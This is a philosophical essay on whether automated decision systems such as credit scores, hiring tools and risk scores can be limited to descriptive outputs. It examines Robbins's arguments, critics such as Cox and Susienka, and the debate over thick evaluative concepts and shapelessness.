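# Descriptive and evaluative automated decisions: whether machines can be kept to stating facts, and where value judgements enter risk scores

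## Description, evaluation and the making of a risk score

Automated systems sort people for banks, courts, employers and border agencies. Some of their output is descriptive, such as a record that a borrower has missed two payments, and some is evaluative, such as a judgement that the borrower is a bad risk. Some writers on the ethics of technology hold that people stay in control of such systems only if machines keep to description and leave evaluation to people. That rule is fairly easy to apply to a label on a photograph but much harder to apply to a risk score, which ranks people by the estimated probability of an outcome such as loan default or rearrest. The difficulty is that a probability looks like a statement of fact, but almost everyone who asks for one wants to know what to do.

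### One image, three kinds of label

Robbins (2020), a philosopher of technology, explains the distinction in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* using the example of software that labels images. Given one picture, the software might attach the labels "man", "black bag" and "inside". It might label the man "suspicious" or "dangerous", or it might label him "bad".

The label "black bag" is a descriptive output. It consists only of a claim about how things are or are likely to be, so someone can in principle check it against the facts, here by looking at the picture again or finding the bag. "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, which evaluates with little or no description. A guard told only that a man is bad learns that somebody disapproves of him, but not what he looks like or what he did. "Suspicious" is a thick evaluative term, which describes and evaluates at once. On Robbins's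 account, the descriptive part might be that a solitary person in a ski mask is loitering and biting his fingernails, and the evaluative part is that this is bad. Robbins wants the machine to stop at "loitering" and "solitary" and a human to decide whether the person is "suspicious".

The vocabulary comes from moral philosophy. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985, though R. M. Hare had separated primarily from secondarily evaluative words as early as 1952. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "courageous" as a standard case: whoever calls Jane courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Its thin terms include "good", "wrong", "permissible" and "ought". For Williams, thick concepts are "action-guiding", because they typically indicate reasons to act, and also "guided by the world", because whether they apply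 depends on the facts. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can pull those two sides apart, and Robbins's remedy for "suspicious" depends a good deal on the answer. (A few writers also use "thin" for plain descriptive words such as "red" and "grass". In the usual sense a thin term is always evaluative.)

An output counts as evaluative if its content states or implies that something is good, bad or acceptable, or that it should be done, so both thick and thin labels are evaluative.

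A lender's software might attach one of three lines to a loan applicant's file: "14% of similar borrowers default", "poor risk", or "decline". The percentage is descriptive, but nobody can check it against this one applicant, who will either repay or not. The lender has to wait, count the defaults among thousands of borrowers with similar files, and see whether the share is close to 14%. Even then, "similar" can only mean similar in the respects that somebody recorded.

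"Poor risk" is a thick term. It means that default is fairly likely and that a lender would do well to avoid a likelihood of that size. "Decline" is harder to classify because it is an instruction rather than a verdict like "bad", so the loan example does not exactly match the photograph example. But "decline" does imply that the lender ought to refuse, and it conveys almost nothing about the applicant. A lender might decline a safe borrower because she asked for a kind of loan that it does not offer.

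### Classification, prediction, recommendation, decision

Robbins calls all three kinds of label "decisions" that machines make. Labelling a picture "man" does not determine how anyone will treat the man, so the word is too broad for lending or sentencing, where four things need separate names.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding document that helps firms work out whether their software falls under the European Union's AI Act, defines predictions, recommendations and decisions. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation is a suggestion of a specific action, product or service, and may be a potential decision, such as a candidate to hire, that people then evaluate. A decision is a conclusion or choice that takes effect without any human intervention. Under the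 guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically. The word "decline" on a screen may therefore be either, depending on whether a loan officer reviews it before a letter goes to the applicant. People also make decisions, and in a bank or a court they often make the final one.

Classification, the remaining item, means assigning a thing to one of a fixed set of categories. The guidelines describe it as something that systems learn. For example, people label e-mails "spam" or "not spam", and the software learns the patterns that distinguish them and uses those patterns to sort new mail. Classification and prediction overlap in practice. Many classifiers first compute a probability and then compare it with a threshold, so "will default" may mean only that the computed probability of default is above 50%.

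These categories do not correspond neatly to description and evaluation. "Man" and "suspicious" are both classifications, but only the second is evaluative. Predictions can also be of either kind: "this borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years" is descriptive, while "this loan will turn out badly" is evaluative. A recommendation is evaluative however it is worded, because it implies that something should be done. A decision, however, can follow from an output with no evaluative content. For example, a bank's software might refuse every applicant whose estimated probability of default exceeds 10%, even if it holds only facts and probabilities about them.

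Statisticians often use "descriptive" more narrowly, for summaries of data already collected. The European Commission uses the word this way when it excludes software meant solely for descriptive analysis from the definition of an AI system. Its example is a dashboard that shows total sales, regional averages and trends but does not recommend which products to promote. A probability of default is not descriptive in this narrow sense, because it concerns something nobody has yet observed. It is still descriptive in the wider sense, because later events can provide evidence for or against it.

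### From record to action

The example below shows how a lender gets from old files to refusing a loan. The bank is imaginary and the numbers are simple, but the steps are the usual ones.

The bank begins with records of earlier borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories, and of how each loan ended. Somebody chose what to record, and the bank has no loan outcomes for the people it turned away. In his dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) places the first set of ethical problems at this point, in the source of the data, the method of collecting them and the labels that people put on them.

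Next the bank picks a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The bank has to define "default", perhaps as being 90 days late within two years, missing any payment, or causing an actual loss. A court system that wants to predict reoffending has a similar choice between rearrest and reconviction. A value judgement might enter when someone chooses which outcome is worth predicting. It might also already be in the records, when the recorded outcome is somebody's opinion. The medical systems in the European Commission's examples, for instance, learn from images that human experts have labelled.

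Next, a learning algorithm goes through the old files and adjusts the weight it gives to each item, such as income or missed payments, until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. People decide which items it may use and set its objective, the quantity it maximises or minimises. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objective from its intended purpose, and the two can differ widely. The bank's purpose might be profit, or lending to more first-time buyers, while the model's objective may be only to keep prediction errors small.

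For a new applicant the model returns a probability, here 0.14. Lenders commonly turn such a number into points. One way is to start from the odds of repayment, which for this applicant are 0.86 to 0.14, or about 6 to 1, and to fix a scale on which 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds:

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 50)

Halving 50 three times gives 6.25, so the applicant's score is three steps of 20 below 600, or about 540. The conversion preserves the information about her, because anyone who knows the formula can turn 540 back into 14%. Without the formula, though, a reader may not know whether 540 is low or high.

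The bank then divides the scale into risk bands, ranges of scores that share one label. It might label every score under 560 "poor risk". Unlike the points, the bands lose information. A loan officer who sees only the label cannot tell an applicant with an 8% chance of default from one with a 40% chance if both score under 560. A value judgement might enter here twice, in where the bank draws the line and in its choice of the word "poor" instead of a name like "band D".

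The last step is the action, which depends on a cut-off, the score or probability at which a person's treatment changes. The cut-off need not coincide with the edge of a band. This bank might refuse loans to applicants who score below 550, which is roughly a 10% chance of default on its scale, and charge a higher rate to those between 550 and 560. It would refuse our applicant, who scored 540.

Any cut-off will put some people on the wrong side. Robbins illustrates the problem with 1,000 airline passengers, of whom 20 are terrorists. Software that flags nobody is 98% accurate, because it is right about the other 980, but it catches no terrorists. Software that flags ten people, nine of them correctly, finds only 45% of the terrorists. It has one false positive (a person flagged who is not a terrorist) and eleven false negatives (terrorists it failed to flag). Tuning it to find more terrorists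 will generally mean flagging more innocent travellers as well. Someone has to decide how many mistakes of one kind to accept in order to reduce the other, and a value judgement might enter here too.

The person who receives the score may add another value judgement by following it, overriding it or asking for more documents, but there may be no such person. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring scenario in which most of the process runs without human involvement. Applicants record video answers to set questions. Software relates their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness, and gives each applicant a suitability score. It learned to do this from interviews with the firm's current employees and from their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a passing score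 and the software lists the applicants who go through. Neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation.

In the hiring case, the data contain value judgements before anybody builds a model, because a performance evaluation is a manager's judgement, whereas a missed payment is an event. The list is a recommendation that the employer look further at the people on it, but for everyone below the threshold it is a decision under the European Commission's definition, because no human being considers them.

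### Meaningful human control

Robbins offers his rule as a way to secure meaningful human control, which means that people can direct an automated system and answer for what it does. The phrase arose in the debate on autonomous weapons. Robbins gives the example of a drone equipped with face recognition and programmed to kill one particular man. If no human could approve or stop the strike, the drone would detect, track and kill the person its software identified as him. If that were the wrong person, it would be unclear who was responsible. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap, and meaningful human control was meant to close it. As Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recount, the idea has since spread to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and the moderation of social media, and critics have complained that it is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete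 guidance.

The best-known attempt to make it precise comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two necessary conditions in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Robbins gives a harder case, in which software marks a man as a terrorist because he downloads extremist magazines and searches for ways to evade surveillance, but he turns out to be writing a doctoral thesis on counter-terrorism. A person who learned this would drop the label, and the software should too. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands it, both technically and morally.

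Robbins sorts most proposals into two groups. Some put requirements on the technology, for example that it explain its outputs or reason about ethics. Others include a human in the process, either "in the loop", approving each output, or "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. He thinks both start too late, because they assume that any task may be given to a machine with the right safeguards. In his view, we should first decide which outputs machines should have at all. His dissertation only suggested that value judgements should not be among them. *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) argues outright that machines should not evaluate, for reasons of accountability, verification and the opacity of machine learning.

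A loan officer under such a rule would see "14% of similar borrowers default" but never "poor risk" or "decline". Whether this would leave her in control depends on two separate questions. The first is whether an output such as the 14% can be purely descriptive, given the choices people made in producing it. The second is whether, if it can, the officer who reads it and then refuses the loan makes the evaluation herself.

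## The arguments for keeping machines to description

Robbins has revised his rule for keeping machines to description more than once. In 2020 he started from accountability. Machines were already assessing loan applicants and offenders awaiting sentence, yet nobody can hold a machine morally accountable for what it does. His main reason for the rule, though, was that anyone who calls a man "suspicious" takes a position on how the world ought to be. If an opaque machine (one whose grounds for an output nobody can inspect) applies the word, people lose control over the verdict on this man and over "what descriptive content grounds evaluative classifications", that is, which facts about a person count against him.

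His example is a white neighbourhood where residents keep calling the police about a "suspicious" person. That person has to deal with the police and also learns that people who look and behave as he does are unwelcome there. If the residents' only reason was that he is black, they have harmed him without justification and should be held accountable. If a camera had labelled him suspicious, it would be less clear whom to blame.

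Robbins offers a narrower hypothesis in the dissertation he completed a year later. He suggests that the outputs requiring an explanation are evaluative ones with morally significant consequences, such as outputs that could lead to someone's surveillance, detention or death. A program that rates songs as "good" would break the 2020 rule but probably not this one, whereas a program that labels defendants "dangerous" would break both. However, he also suggests in the same passage that machines should produce no value judgements at all, so the limit is not firm.

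By 2023 Robbins had conceded that machines sorting things by statistical patterns are not evaluating. A system that declared social interaction bad would be evaluating no more than a magic 8 ball that gave the same answer, but in both cases people would have delegated an output with evaluative content. If machines cannot evaluate, a ban on their evaluating would be pointless. The rule therefore has to be about outputs, and *What machines shouldn’t do* explains it as a rule against "delegating evaluative outputs to machines".

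That paper gives four arguments for the rule, concerning testing, moral agency, the power to change our values, and the considerations that justify an evaluation. These arguments may not all support the same rule.

### Whether anyone can test an evaluation

Robbins holds that it is wrong to use a machine that seldom succeeds, and equally wrong to use one outside testing without knowing how often it succeeds. The 2025 paper claims that nobody can measure how effective evaluative outputs are. If that is right, then outside testing, nobody should use a machine that produces them. The obvious reason to accept the claim is that we have no further fact to check a label like "bad" against.

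His dissertation has a good example of the opposite case in Cortis, software that analyses the live sound of an emergency call and returns "true" if the voice pattern is one associated with cardiac arrest. Robbins considers the four possible results. A correct "true" may save a life, and a mistaken one sends an ambulance unnecessarily. A correct "false" changes nothing. A mistaken "false" is the worst result, but he thinks it leaves the patient no worse off than a call without the software. This assumes that the operator does not become less alert when the software returns "false". People can weigh these risks without knowing how Cortis reaches its answers, because they know what would make each answer right.

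The estimate that 14% of similar borrowers default is more like Cortis than like "bad". A bank can count defaults and a court service can count rearrests, so the testing argument gives no reason to keep such probabilities away from machines. The argument does apply to "poor risk", if the phrase means more than a range of probabilities. The bank could define a poor risk as anyone with a default probability above 10% and then test the label against its records. But counting defaults could only show how often these borrowers default, not whether 10% is too many.

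Descriptive outputs are not always testable either. Robbins imagines an algorithm that searches social media posts for the people most at risk of becoming radicalised. It might produce fewer false positives than human analysts do, but he thinks this would be next to impossible to confirm, especially before anyone had used the algorithm. "Radicalised" is hardly a neutral word, so this is not a purely descriptive example. A clearer problem arises when acting on a prediction makes it impossible to check. A court that detains a defendant because he is likely to be rearrested will never find out whether he would have been. The testing argument therefore supports limiting machines to testable outputs, which is different from limiting them to descriptive ones.

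Human evaluations are no easier to test. If no fact makes "suspicious" correct, nobody can work out a security guard's success rate either. Evaluators sometimes doubt their own judgements too. Inzlicht (2026), an academic, describes ranking 30 students for a federal award and cutting 200 job applications to a shortlist. He has little confidence in his comparisons because he knows that a candidate's place in the pile and his own mood skew them. This is one man's account, but most people who have marked a stack of essays will recognise it.

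So the testing argument by itself counts against evaluation by people as well as machines. But we let guards, judges and examiners evaluate, and Robbins does not want to stop them. He needs another reason to accept an untestable evaluation from a person, and the most natural one is that a person can be held accountable for it.

### Who answers for an output

The argument from moral agency is that evaluating requires moral agency, which machines lack, so people should not delegate evaluative outputs to them. One reason to accept the first premise is that moral judgement depends on certain capacities. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* bases the moral side of judgement on capacities such as imagination, valuation and empathy. Accountability is a stronger reason. If someone calls a neighbour suspicious, others can ask her to defend the remark and blame her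 if she cannot.

The 2023 concession complicates this argument. If a machine no more evaluates than a magic 8 ball does, its lack of agency cannot be a flaw in its evaluations, because it makes none. The worry must then be that people will treat its output as an evaluation when nobody has made one. But sometimes a person has made one. A bank's credit director who decides to label every score under 560 "poor risk" has made an evaluation and can answer for it, even if software prints the label. On this reading, the argument requires only that an identifiable person answer for each evaluative output, which is much less than a ban.

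Another problem is that the argument may rule out description by machines as well as evaluation. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a being without moral agency cannot even state facts. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker. If I assert that a thing is pure copper, I must give reasons if challenged, and I also commit myself to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. Some of these commitments are practical. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that he should now grab his favourite toy and leave, has not understood what he said.

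If asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible, then only a being that can bear responsibility can assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady think machines cannot bear it, because a responsible being must be able to feel remorse and be an appropriate target of punishment. We could not tell whether something that looks like a filing cabinet felt remorse or only displayed it. They add that readers who reject this explanation can still accept the conclusion if they have another reason to think machines are not full moral agents. It follows that a machine's output of "loitering" is not testimony and, on its own, gives a guard no reason to believe or do anything.

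Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" in front of red things, which it does reliably. A listener may infer that something red is nearby, much as she might from a photocell. But the parrot is at most a measuring instrument, and the listener forms the belief and answers for it. Sparrow and Flenady place AI outputs in the same class, holding that they are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for them. We rarely notice this because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before we encounter it. If someone challenges the person who vouched, "the machine said so" may excuse her but does not justify the claim. She has to give reasons for relying on the machine.

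Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* discusses the related view that scientists can rely on an AI application in research but cannot trust it, because it cannot take responsibility. Koskinen also considers an alternative view, that the scientist and the application form one extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole.

If Sparrow and Flenady are right, moral agency cannot be what separates "loitering" from "suspicious", since both need a person to vouch for them. Robbins could reject Brandom's theory, which is controversial. Sparrow and Flenady themselves cite a book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that attributes meaningful content to AI outputs. He could also accept the theory and argue that some outputs are harder to vouch for than others. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may not need to explain a machine's workings to vouch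 for it. It may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have watched it over time and found it reliable. She can check "loitering" against the footage and a default rate against the bank's books. She has nothing similar to check "suspicious" against, so she would have to know the grounds for the label and endorse them herself. This seems to be the best version of the argument from agency, but it depends on the argument about testing.

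Sparrow and Flenady do not think reliability would settle whether a system should be used. Suppose the police treat its predictions as grounds for arresting members of a minority that they have long over-policed. Experts may testify that the system works, but whether to keep using it also depends on the history of the police and on what people think policing is for. A list of enemy positions might contain no evaluative words, but Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine that only supplied lists of targets would be no less troubling than one that fired, if people routinely attacked whatever was on the list.

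### Written rules and learned rules

The argument about values starts from the neighbourhood case. Whoever settles which facts make a person "suspicious", or a "good candidate", gradually influences what other people approve of. Machines should not have that influence, so they should not produce evaluative outputs. Robbins's example of a harmful delegation of the reasons behind an evaluation is the recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it showed bias against women. His milder example is a program that writes your shopping list from your past purchases. It might list whatever you are most likely to buy, which may or may not be a good reason to buy it, and you cannot tell what other factors affect the list. He compares this to letting your child decide on the groceries.

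It is plausible that labels change values in this way, but the claim needs evidence. It is less clear why machines would be a special case. Bank managers have always influenced what counts as a respectable borrower, and applicants have never had much control over that either. A defender of the rule could reply, with some force, that an applicant can argue with a manager and that one widely used program reaches more people than any manager does.

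Keeping machines to description might weaken their influence on our values but would not end it, because descriptions can influence values too. A guard who sees "loitering" and "solitary" on a screen all day will pay attention to people who stand about alone, and may come to think worse of them. Somebody chose those words from the countless true things a camera could report.

The last of the four arguments, about justifying considerations, best explains why evaluation should be different. Software that detects a cardiac arrest is correct whatever pattern it used, but we assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it. If a manager calls an employee lazy because of his accent, she has judged him badly, even if he happens to be lazy. According to *What machines shouldn't do*, contemporary AI cannot provide the considerations behind its evaluations, so we have no way to assess them.

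Robbins argues in his dissertation that building machines that explain themselves would not help. A person who checks an explanation must already know which reasons would be good enough. If she knows that, he thinks, machine learning is unnecessary, because she can write the reasons down as rules for an ordinary program to apply. His example is an autonomous weapon that explains why it is about to kill a suspected terrorist. If we know what would justify the killing, we can set out the procedure in advance and leave a human in control of it.

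This is why Robbins treats two kinds of lending software differently. He sees little wrong with a program that applies rules written by people. It doesn't get tired or have bad days, so it may well apply the rules more consistently than a loan officer. He objects to a program that learns from past loans and forms its own rules, which nobody can read. He distinguishes between being better at acting in a particular moral situation and being better at deciding what is moral. A machine might be better at acting, but when it forms its own rules for refusing people, it is in effect deciding what is moral.

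However, both programs print "decline". If the program with written rules is acceptable, then the problem with the other one is where its considerations came from, not that its output is evaluative. Robbins could reply that the first program only passes on an evaluation that people have already made, which seems right. But a bank could say the same about a learned model if the bank uses it only to estimate the probability of default and writes the rule "refuse anyone above 10%" itself.

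Robbins's claim that known reasons make machine learning unnecessary also does not always hold in lending. A credit officer may know that income and missed payments are fair things to consider and that an applicant's religion is not, but still not know how much two missed payments should count against a steady income. How much each of them raises the chance of default is a factual question that old loan files can help answer. A model with a dozen weights that anyone can read, all on items the officer has approved, can be learned from data without being opaque, so it fits neither of Robbins's two cases.

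In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, questions whether people provide the considerations either. Cox observes that critics of machine judges want not just a respectable justification but an "aligned explanation", in which the stated reasons match the ones that actually produced the decision. Others have pointed out that human minds are black boxes too, and that judges sometimes hide their biases. Cox adds that even an honest judge who knows her own reasons and all the facts may be unsure what she ought to do, which Cox calls normative uncertainty. For example, someone might know exactly whom a driverless car will hit if it turns, and how badly, and still not know whether it should turn.

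A judge who responds rationally to this uncertainty will not usually give an aligned explanation. Suppose a judge thinks it slightly more likely that justice calls for a long sentence, but passes a shorter one because an undeserved long sentence would be the worse mistake. Her written opinion will probably defend the shorter sentence on legal grounds and leave out the hedging. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer human judges to machines. That seems a little strong as a reply to Robbins, because a higher court can still examine and reject the reasons in an incomplete opinion, and a bare score contains no reasons. But Cox's point does mean that people and machines differ in degree here, and Robbins's argument is easier to state if the difference is absolute.

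### A right to the better decision

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to look for something special about human decisions. Cox calls their reasoning the "Better Decision Argument" and attributes it to Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese, among others. They first observe that automated decisions already contain human judgement, because developers and regulators decide in advance what a system should do. They infer that people who demand a human decision must want human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has encountered and classified someone. They then go through the values that supposedly require a person at that moment and argue that none of them does.

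Bias is the easiest case. Humans are often biased too, so the sensible response to a biased machine is to repair it, or to use whichever of the two is less biased. The argument about dignity is similar. An official can treat a benefits claimant as a number just as easily as a computer can, and a quick answer from a machine may sometimes respect her more than a slow one from a person. On this view, these values give people a right to the better decision rather than to a human one, and the limits on using machines are technical.

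Machines have to follow instructions that somebody set in advance, and they may cope badly with surprises. Cox discusses driverless cars that meet kangaroos. A good human driver might handle a kangaroo better, but kangaroos are rare in most places, and a car that handles ordinary hazards better could still be the better choice overall. A bank might make much the same argument about an applicant with an unusual history.

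A defender of automated decisions might argue that consistency is a form of fairness. Two applicants with identical files should get the same answer, but human officers sometimes give them different ones because one officer is stricter than another or is tired. This is a strong point in favour of machines, and keeping them to description would sacrifice part of the benefit, because two officers could still evaluate the same probability differently. But consistency only helps if the rule is a good one. Software that marks down everyone from a certain district treats those people alike and may wrong all of them, while with several officers at least some might have got a fair hearing.

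The Better Decision Argument is most convincing where everyone agrees on what would be better. Fewer deaths on the road are better, and we can count them. It is harder to say what makes a criminal sentence better, and Robbins's arguments about testing and justification are strongest here. Huq himself made an exception for "difficult and inescapably normative questions of aggregation, distribution, and belonging". Cox notes that this exception looks less secure than it did in 2020, because it rested partly on the limits of machines at the time, and software now writes superficially plausible legal opinions.

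She prefers to attack the argument's basic premise, that we either know what "better" is or can just pick an objective and build it into the machine. She thinks that just picking ignores the stakes and violates dominance, the principle that you should not choose an option when another is at least as good on every view you take seriously and better on one of them.

Suppose a lender's directors think they should probably care only about profit, but take seriously the view that they should also avoid ruining borrowers. They settle on profit and build software to maximise it. If two lending plans earn the same profit, the software violates dominance by ranking them equally, even though one bankrupts fewer families and no view the directors hold counts against it. If the plan that bankrupts more families earns slightly more, the software will choose it however many families it ruins, so its choice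 doesn't reflect what is at stake if the less favoured view is correct. A thoughtful director would probably notice both problems.

Designers could try to include their moral doubts in the objective, and Cox claims only that fixed objectives can rule out a rational response to uncertainty, not that they must. Her objection also applies outside machine learning, because a lending rule that people wrote years ago is just as fixed. The kind of program that Robbins accepts may therefore have the same defect.

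### Dignity when the machine is right

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, is not persuaded that machines can respect dignity as well as officials do. She argues that handing certain decisions to AI risks degrading people even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She has in mind relationships that already carry duties, such as a judge's with defendants and victims or a doctor's with patients.

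Susienka's argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which roughly means giving proper weight in what you do to the fact that someone is a person. When a court sends a man to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save him, she thinks he deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for his particular life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. He deserves it even when the decision is correct, so it involves more than being available for blame if something goes wrong. She also thinks that people who hand the decision to a machine give up part of their responsibility for their society and weaken their own capacity to exercise it.

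An advocate of the better decision will say that plenty of officials do not bear any moral weight. A judge who spends thirty seconds on each file hardly appreciates what prison will mean for the defendant. Susienka can accept this. A human decision makes recognition respect possible without guaranteeing it, so her argument puts a demand on judges as well as on the designers of software. (She cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but on Cox's account he rejects a general right of that kind and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.)

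The question is harder when the machine is more accurate. A patient might reasonably prefer a correct diagnosis from software to a mistaken one from a doctor who appreciates her situation. Susienka shows at most that something is lost when AI decides, and whether that loss outweighs a gain in accuracy will vary from case to case. She suitably limits her conclusion to a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones. An ordinary loan application would probably not be among them, since a bank owes a stranger who applies for credit much less than a judge owes a defendant.

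Susienka's argument from dignity also supports a different rule from the one Robbins proposes. Suppose a program refuses parole to everyone whose estimated probability of rearrest exceeds 30%, and no human looks at the cases. Its estimates may be entirely descriptive, but nobody has borne the moral weight of the refusals. Now suppose a judge receives a file marked "dangerous", thinks hard about the man and his circumstances, and reaches her own decision. The label breaks Robbins's rule, yet the man has received the respect that Susienka thinks he deserves. Susienka's argument would count against the label only if such labels make it harder for judges to think for themselves.

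## Whether words such as "dangerous" and "creditworthy" can be made purely factual

Robbins's plan to replace "suspicious" with "loitering" and "solitary" works only if a thick term can be separated into a description, which a machine can supply, and an evaluation, which a person can add. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether thick terms can be separated in this way. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) calls those who think they can separationists. He disagrees with them, but he gives their case at length and admits that he has no conclusive argument against it.

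### A description plus an attitude

For a separationist, someone who calls a dog dangerous both describes it as likely to hurt somebody and takes a negative view of that. R. M. Hare, the classic source for this position, thought of the evaluation as something like a command. Other separationists treat it as an expression of feeling, or as a judgement that the thing is bad. These differences hardly matter for Robbins's purposes, since on any of these views a machine could in principle produce the description without the evaluation.

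Kirchin illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. In a culture where nobody minds people being fat, some slim teenagers begin to say "fat" with disgust. Blackburn writes their version of the word with a downward arrow. The teenagers and their elders agree about who is fat and differ only in tone. In time the tone might become so firmly attached to the word that nobody notices it any more. Separationists think that "cruel" and "kind" also combine a description with an attitude, though they don't claim that ordinary speakers can tell the two apart.

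The theory accounts well for words whose evaluation varies. "Industrious" is usually praise, but a supervisor might say it with regret about a graduate student who works so hard that they lose sight of the larger problem. "Dangerous" varies too. Kirchin points out that the danger of a cliff edge is normally a reason to keep off it but can sometimes be a reason to walk along it. A separationist can say that the description stays the same while the attitude changes. Kirchin prefers to say that "dangerous" is a single evaluative concept covering a range of attitudes, and that speakers sometimes use it without taking a stance for or against.

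Other words seem to require an attitude. On one version of separationism, the licensing model, a speaker may use a word only if she shares the attitude that goes with it, so someone who does not share it will avoid the word even when she agrees about the facts. Suppose "suspicious" works this way, and two guards see the same man hanging around, but only one of them has anything against that. He will tick the "suspicious" box and his colleague will leave it empty, and the labelled data will not show that they saw the same behaviour.

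Hare's critics rejected his view that thick concepts divide into descriptive and evaluative parts. Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch questioned it in an Oxford seminar they ran in the late 1950s, and Bernard Williams, who later rejected it too, named the seminar as one of his inspirations. Hilary Putnam imagined a historian who describes someone as cruel. The word helps readers understand how that person felt and acted and how others saw him. It is hard to say how much of this readers would still understand if the word no longer expressed condemnation.

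The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out Foot's argument, which uses the example of "rude". She thought that if you accept that a remark caused offence by indicating a lack of respect, you cannot consistently deny that it was rude. But calling it rude condemns it, so a condemnation would follow from a statement of fact. If Foot is right, some descriptions already commit the reader to an evaluation, so limiting machines to description protects people less than Robbins hopes.

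The usual reply is that the same reasoning would let us infer "lewd" from "overt sexual display", and "bad in a certain way" from "lewd", yet many people accept that something is an overt sexual display and see nothing to condemn. That seems right about "lewd", but it may not settle the matter, because someone who accepts the facts and refuses the word could be like someone who agrees that something is a dried plum but won't call it a prune. But it is also doubtful that "a lack of respect" was a plain fact to begin with.

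### Why the list of facts might never end

The most influential argument against separationism is John McDowell's, which Blackburn named shapelessness. It starts from the modest assumption that people do not sort things at whim. Something must link all the actions we call kind and set them apart from the rest. Approval can't be that link, because we also approve of brave actions and good jokes. If separationists are right, then, a description must distinguish kind actions from the other things we approve of, and it should be possible in principle to write that description down.

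Kirchin uses the word "kind" to show why it is difficult to define such words by facts alone. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing might be kinder despite the risk to her teeth. A change in the facts explains each change in the verdict. But the list of combinations of facts that make an action kind keeps growing, and those combinations may have nothing relevant in common except that they make actions kind.

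"Suspicious" seems to behave in the same way. A man who stands outside a jeweller's shop for twenty minutes at closing time is suspicious, but not if there is a bus stop beside him. If he has let three buses go, he is suspicious again, unless he is holding flowers and keeps looking up the road. A woman who walks through a car park trying the car doors is also clearly suspicious, though she has almost nothing in common with the man.

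McDowell concluded that "however long a list we give" of the cases an evaluative word applies to, there may be no purely descriptive way to group just those cases. If so, someone who did not grasp the point of calling people suspicious could memorise every past case and still not know whether the word applied to the next one. Kirchin illustrates this with an outsider, such as an anthropologist, who follows a member of a community and notes the descriptive features of everything that person calls kind. She then has to judge whether new actions are kind without drawing on any evaluative understanding of her own.

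Kirchin is harder on this argument than most opponents of separationism. If there were only 20,005 ways for an action to be kind, someone could list them all. The argument therefore works only if the variety is infinite, and the only support for that is examples like the chocolate, which mainly persuade people who already doubt separationism. Someone impressed by how often scientists have found a simple pattern behind apparent disorder will expect one here too. Kirchin keeps a weaker version of the argument. Even an outsider who had found the complete pattern could never be sure that she had it, whereas ordinary speakers use "kind" with some confidence, which is odd if all they have is a descriptive pattern. He thinks this might shift the burden of proof to separationists, but it does not refute them.

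A different objection is that shapelessness has little to do with evaluation. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that many non-evaluative terms would be shapeless too. The physical states that amount to pain in different creatures, for instance, may have nothing in common except their role in those creatures' lives. "Loitering" seems to be another such term, because people who loiter differ from people who wait, queue or rest mostly in their purposes, and no list of positions and durations will reliably separate them. A rule that limited machines to words we can reduce to measurements would therefore exclude not only "suspicious" but also "loitering", Robbins's own example of a good output.

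### A classifier as the outsider

Kirchin's outsider is an anthropologist, but a classifier trained on human labels is in much the same position. Suppose guards label 50,000 film clips as "suspicious" or "not suspicious", and software trained on them produces labels that match the guards' on 95% of new clips. The software seems to have extended the guards' list without understanding the point of the word.

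This gives some reason to doubt the shapelessness argument. Kirchin's outsider only writes down what she has seen. She doesn't know which features matter, and Kirchin thinks she could complete the list only by luck. A learning algorithm can do better because it estimates which combinations of features go with the label and how strongly, so its success on new clips would not be luck.

Still, 95% agreement falls well short of what a separationist needs, because the argument is about every possible case, including odd ones like the man with the flowers. The clips the software gets wrong may be exactly these cases. The software may also have picked up something that merely correlates with the guards' verdicts, such as the time of night or people's skin colour. It would then agree with the guards only while the correlation lasted.

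Even perfect agreement would not give us the description that Robbins wants. The software's rule is a formula with perhaps millions of weights, applied to the brightness of pixels. Väyrynen treats shapelessness as a claim about whether a pattern exists, so even a pattern too complex for anyone to put into words would count against it. That may matter in metaethics, but such a pattern is not much use to a guard, who cannot check a man against a million weights. It is also not much better than no pattern for someone who wants to keep control of the machine.

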